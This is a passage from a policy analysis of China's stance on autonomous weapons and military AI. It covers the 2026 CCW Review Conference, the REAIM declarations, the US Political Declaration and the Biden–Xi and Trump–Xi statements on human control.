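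China responded at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in the week after the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the report, praised the chair and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. The delegate said China hoped the conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. The delegate did not raise any of Turkey's reservations or ask for a treaty. Austria had just asked for one, warning that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing.

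The welcome is modest evidence of what China would accept. China endorsed, without public complaint, a text under which autonomous weapons need some control and some human judgement. But the text is not binding and leaves room for the supervised weapons that China wants to keep, so China gave up little by agreeing. There is clearer evidence that China supports the talks themselves. It helped pay for delegates from countries outside the treaty to attend both GGE sessions in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

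### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to the Review Conference with a proposal to start treaty negotiations. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after a night of bargaining.

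ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will recommend whether to give the instrument legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

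Campaigners called this two more years of delay, and they have a point, since any state can still block the result. But the mandate is a small step forward, because the GGE can now draft an instrument, whereas from 2024 to 2026 it could only formulate "elements of an instrument". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result significant progress in a statement reproduced in law professor Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

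The American and Russian objections are fairly clear. Russia said in September that existing law was enough, that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that LAWS could even reduce harm to civilians. The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo article that Ziegler quotes. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of such negotiations.

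China's declared position differs from both, because it supports a treaty in principle. It is much less clear how far China acted on that support in November. ABC News does not mention China, and the Swissinfo article lists the United States "among others" as opponents of the mandate. China was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, although sponsoring the proposal would have been an easy way to show that it now considered conditions mature.

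Under the consensus rule, Russia's rejection of the word "negotiate" also meant that no other government, including China, had to reveal whether it would have accepted the word. China could have behaved in much the same way whether it was ready to negotiate or preferred to wait. It will find it harder to avoid an answer when the GGE has to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, unless Russia or the United States again objects first. By then states will have had an agreed working definition for up to two years, and China would need to give another reason for waiting.

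## The declarations China has endorsed, declined or agreed with Washington

Because the Geneva talks run on consensus, China has mostly not had to show there which limits it would refuse. Elsewhere it has had to choose, and since 2023 it has endorsed one international text on military AI and stayed out of three others. It has also agreed with the United States on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, two months after declining a text with a broader version of the same idea.

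### Three summits and an American declaration

In February 2023, China was among about 60 countries that endorsed the first text, a modest "call to action" with no legal force, at the REAIM summit in The Hague, according to Lee's 2024 Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. A later Reuters story, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that China also stayed out in 2023. But it also reports that countries endorsed a "blueprint" at both early summits, and the Blueprint dates only from 2024, so Lee's account is probably right.

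The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a longer text, the 20-paragraph Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024). The 61 governments that endorsed it acknowledged that responsibility can never pass to machines, that people should keep "appropriate" involvement in the use of force, and that military staff should be able to understand and trace what the software produces. They committed to more discussion of testing, monitoring and national oversight, and encouraged one another to exchange information. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, considered the Blueprint a step up from the call to action and singled out its provisions on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data (RSIS, 2025).

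The Blueprint does not ban any weapon, and one paragraph says that responsible use need not hamper research and development. A country could endorse it and still send forty drones to search a valley and attack anything that matches a target profile.

China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied with a list of principles: prudence, AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the Blueprint or give a reason for declining it.

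Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal but, again, did not explain it. The article reports that China's delegate, Ma Shengkun, urged states at the summit to assess risks, train their personnel, and avoid miscalculation and arms races. The Blueprint covers all of these, so China must have objected to something else.

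Washington unveiled the US Political Declaration, a separate initiative, at the Hague summit and revised it later in 2023. It had 32 endorsing states on 1 November, according to Steene and Jenks's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported 45 by the middle of that month, with China "notably absent". Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the total at 54 by March 2024.

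The declaration contains ten measures. States should review whether their AI systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, test them throughout their service and define their uses clearly. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An army that endorsed this last measure would have difficulty justifying a drone with neither a radio nor a self-destruct timer. China had already accepted much the same principle in its 2022 working paper in Geneva.

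At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, according to Dawn. The official list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45. China is not on it, and neither is the United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint.

The new text, *Pathways to Action*, is more practical than the earlier ones. In it, REAIM recommended that governments keep audit trails, report incidents, review the legality of new weapons and appoint one official to coordinate the work. It said that software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" their judgement. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information about their policies and legal reviews, arrange visits to each other's facilities and set up crisis communications.

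China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control. Li also said China would continue to "advance military intelligentization", stay out of an AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency", according to a ministry summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### The nuclear clause

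The Blueprint's strongest language concerns nuclear weapons. It calls for states to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

The wording comes from the State Department, which put a nearly identical sentence in the first version of the Political Declaration, quoted in February 2023 by the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The revised version of November 2023 does not contain it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, confirms that the nuclear norms "were removed from the original version" and urges the United States to seek a new consensus on them. The clause reappeared in the Blueprint ten months after the revision.

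Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase that appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

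The Lima sentence overlaps with the Blueprint but is much narrower. Suppose a program scans satellite data and reports an incoming missile attack, a second program recommends retaliation, and a leader with ten minutes to decide gives the order. Both governments could say this procedure complies with the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. It would probably breach the Blueprint, because the warning and the recommendation were critical to "informing" the decision and nobody controlled either of them. The Blueprint also covers "executing" the decision, meaning the steps between the order and the launch.

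*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief on Chinese thinking about AI and nuclear weapons, reports that Chinese analysts worry AI could shorten the time for decisions and misjudge an attack because of poor data. They think this could lead a state to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. The Lima statement addresses that danger only if "control over the decision" includes control over the information behind it, and neither government has said that it does.

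The Lima statement therefore rules out the explanation that China refused in Seoul because it objects to the principle of human control over nuclear use. China might still have rejected the Blueprint's full clause in another setting. The statement also required China to give up little, since a Party leadership that guards its command of the army so closely has no obvious wish to let software start a nuclear war.

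The US readout of the meeting also included a sentence about developing military AI prudently, which was missing from the main Chinese readout. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a few hours later, included the sentence, so the omission was not a disagreement.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

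At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) described a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel does not restrain either army, but in a crisis it could let one side explain that a drone had malfunctioned.

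The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should cooperate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions.

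The next day on American television, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

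These are very different commitments. If people must take part in every military decision, someone has to approve each strike, or at least supervise it. That would rule out the forty drones if nobody supervised them, and probably also the target-assignment software that two Chinese air defence officers described in 2025. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, the PLA could use both. A commander would order the attack and the machines would carry it out, which is roughly the division of labour that writers in *PLA Daily* already accept.

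Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because the first Chinese readout from Lima also omitted something that both leaders had affirmed. But his claim still calls for caution, since he runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon, and was listing the achievements of Trump's trip. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", yet Xinhua's English account of the November meeting still uses "artificial intelligence". American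 officials may sometimes report agreement when Xi has simply not objected.

For now, Bessent's account is modest evidence that Xi would accept a human decision before a major attack, but very weak evidence that he would accept human approval of individual strikes. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

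### Why China stayed out

Any explanation for China's refusals has to fit the nuclear statement as well, and preferably the 2023 call to action.

| Explanation | The three texts China has not joined | The Lima statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China rejects rules led by the US and its allies | Fits two well, A Coruña less well | Fits, because China negotiated it as an equal |
| China prefers UN forums | Fits | Does not fit |
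| China protects its nuclear secrets | Fits only the Blueprint | Fits, because the sentence is so narrow |
| China wants freedom to develop weapons | Fits | Fits |
| China is reluctant to accept transparency | Fits | Fits, because it requires no disclosure |

According to Geopolitechs' summary of an article by *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang, China did not endorse the A Coruña declaration because it believed the existing framework could entrench "Western-dominated technological hegemony". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada had given a similar explanation after the Seoul summit, citing Western dominance of the rules.

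The texts offer good support for this view. Washington wrote the Political Declaration, and the Blueprint borrows its nuclear clause from the declaration's first version. One paragraph of the Blueprint also acknowledges the declaration by name, alongside the Geneva talks and other initiatives. By endorsing the Blueprint, China would have given some recognition to an American project it had declined to join. In Lima, by contrast, Chinese diplomats helped settle the wording of the sentence, which included no list of other countries' principles.

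The argument is weaker for A Coruña, since the United States did not sign that text either. Most signatories are American allies or partners, but Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, also signed, as did Ghana, Kenya and Senegal. China's endorsement of the 2023 call to action, which came from a summit hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea, also weakens the argument.

The second explanation, that China prefers UN forums, is the one Chinese officials come closest to giving themselves. Li told the A Coruña summit that states should support the United Nations "in playing its due role". This preference could be one reason for the refusals, but it cannot be a firm rule, because China accepted both the call to action and the Lima statement outside the UN. REAIM does not claim to replace UN work either, since the A Coruña text describes its summits as a complement to other initiatives and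 takes note of two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. China has also abstained in General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, so moving a text to the UN would not guarantee its support.

The explanation that China is protecting nuclear secrets is inferred more from Chinese fears than from arguments its officials have made. China needs some of its missiles to survive a first attack so that it can strike back. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American AI could find China's launchers on land and at sea. A government with this fear might avoid making promises about its warning systems and launch procedures, in case other states later asked how it was keeping them.

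This would explain why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Blueprint's clause. It would not explain why China has not joined the revised Political Declaration or the A Coruña text, since neither has a nuclear clause.

Some observers had suspected after the Seoul summit that China wanted freedom to develop weapons, and Jin was unusually frank about it. Jin wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to preserve "strategic space" for its own research, development and deployment. A reporter's signed article is weak evidence of official policy, but it shows that a Chinese journalist can publish this argument, which reflects poorly on a government that asks great powers for restraint.

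None of these texts would take a weapon away from the PLA. They are not binding, and the Blueprint expressly protects research. A government might still reasonably worry about what they could lead to. Steene, who helped develop the Political Declaration at the Pentagon, and Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, described it as only "a first step". Its sponsors hoped it would lead to strong international norms. Each REAIM text has also been more detailed than the one before. China accepted the modest call to action, then stayed out as the recommendations became more specific, as one would expect of a government that wants to keep its options open.

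Jin also complained that the A Coruña text was vague and not binding, and that signing it therefore had limited value. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing strategic space, since a text too weak to matter cannot restrict anybody's research. It is also hard to reconcile with China's agreement to the Lima statement, which is a single sentence with no legal force.

Jin argued that defence secrets make any rules on military AI hard to verify, and considered this an obstacle for both China and the United States. All three texts that China has not joined involve some disclosure, but Biden and Xi did not promise any in their agreement. States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and the Blueprint encourages governments to exchange information and lessons. The A Coruña text goes furthest, making suggestions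 about legal reviews and visits to facilities.

These requests are soft, however. Steene and Jenks explain that "auditable" in the Political Declaration means auditable by a country's own defence staff, not by foreigners. In A Coruña, states were asked to share only what was consistent with their national security. China could have endorsed all three texts and revealed almost nothing. If transparency was the problem, Chinese officials were probably more worried about the questions that would follow than about the texts.

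A wish for freedom of action and a reluctance to be transparent best fit China's whole record, including its endorsement of the 2023 call to action, whose modest content is consistent with both. The two motives are hard to separate because every text that China has stayed out of combines recommended practices with some disclosure. They also apply to other countries. Jin attributed the American refusal in A Coruña to a wish for flexibility in deploying military AI and a wish to avoid transparency.

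Objection to American leadership probably matters as well. It best explains why China has not joined the Political Declaration, which asks for little that Chinese diplomats have not already recommended elsewhere. The new incident channel could help show how much this objection matters. If China uses the channel to tell Washington about failures in its military systems, it will disclose more than any of the three texts required, and its objection will look like one to American leadership. If it keeps military systems out of the channel, secrecy will look like the better explanation.
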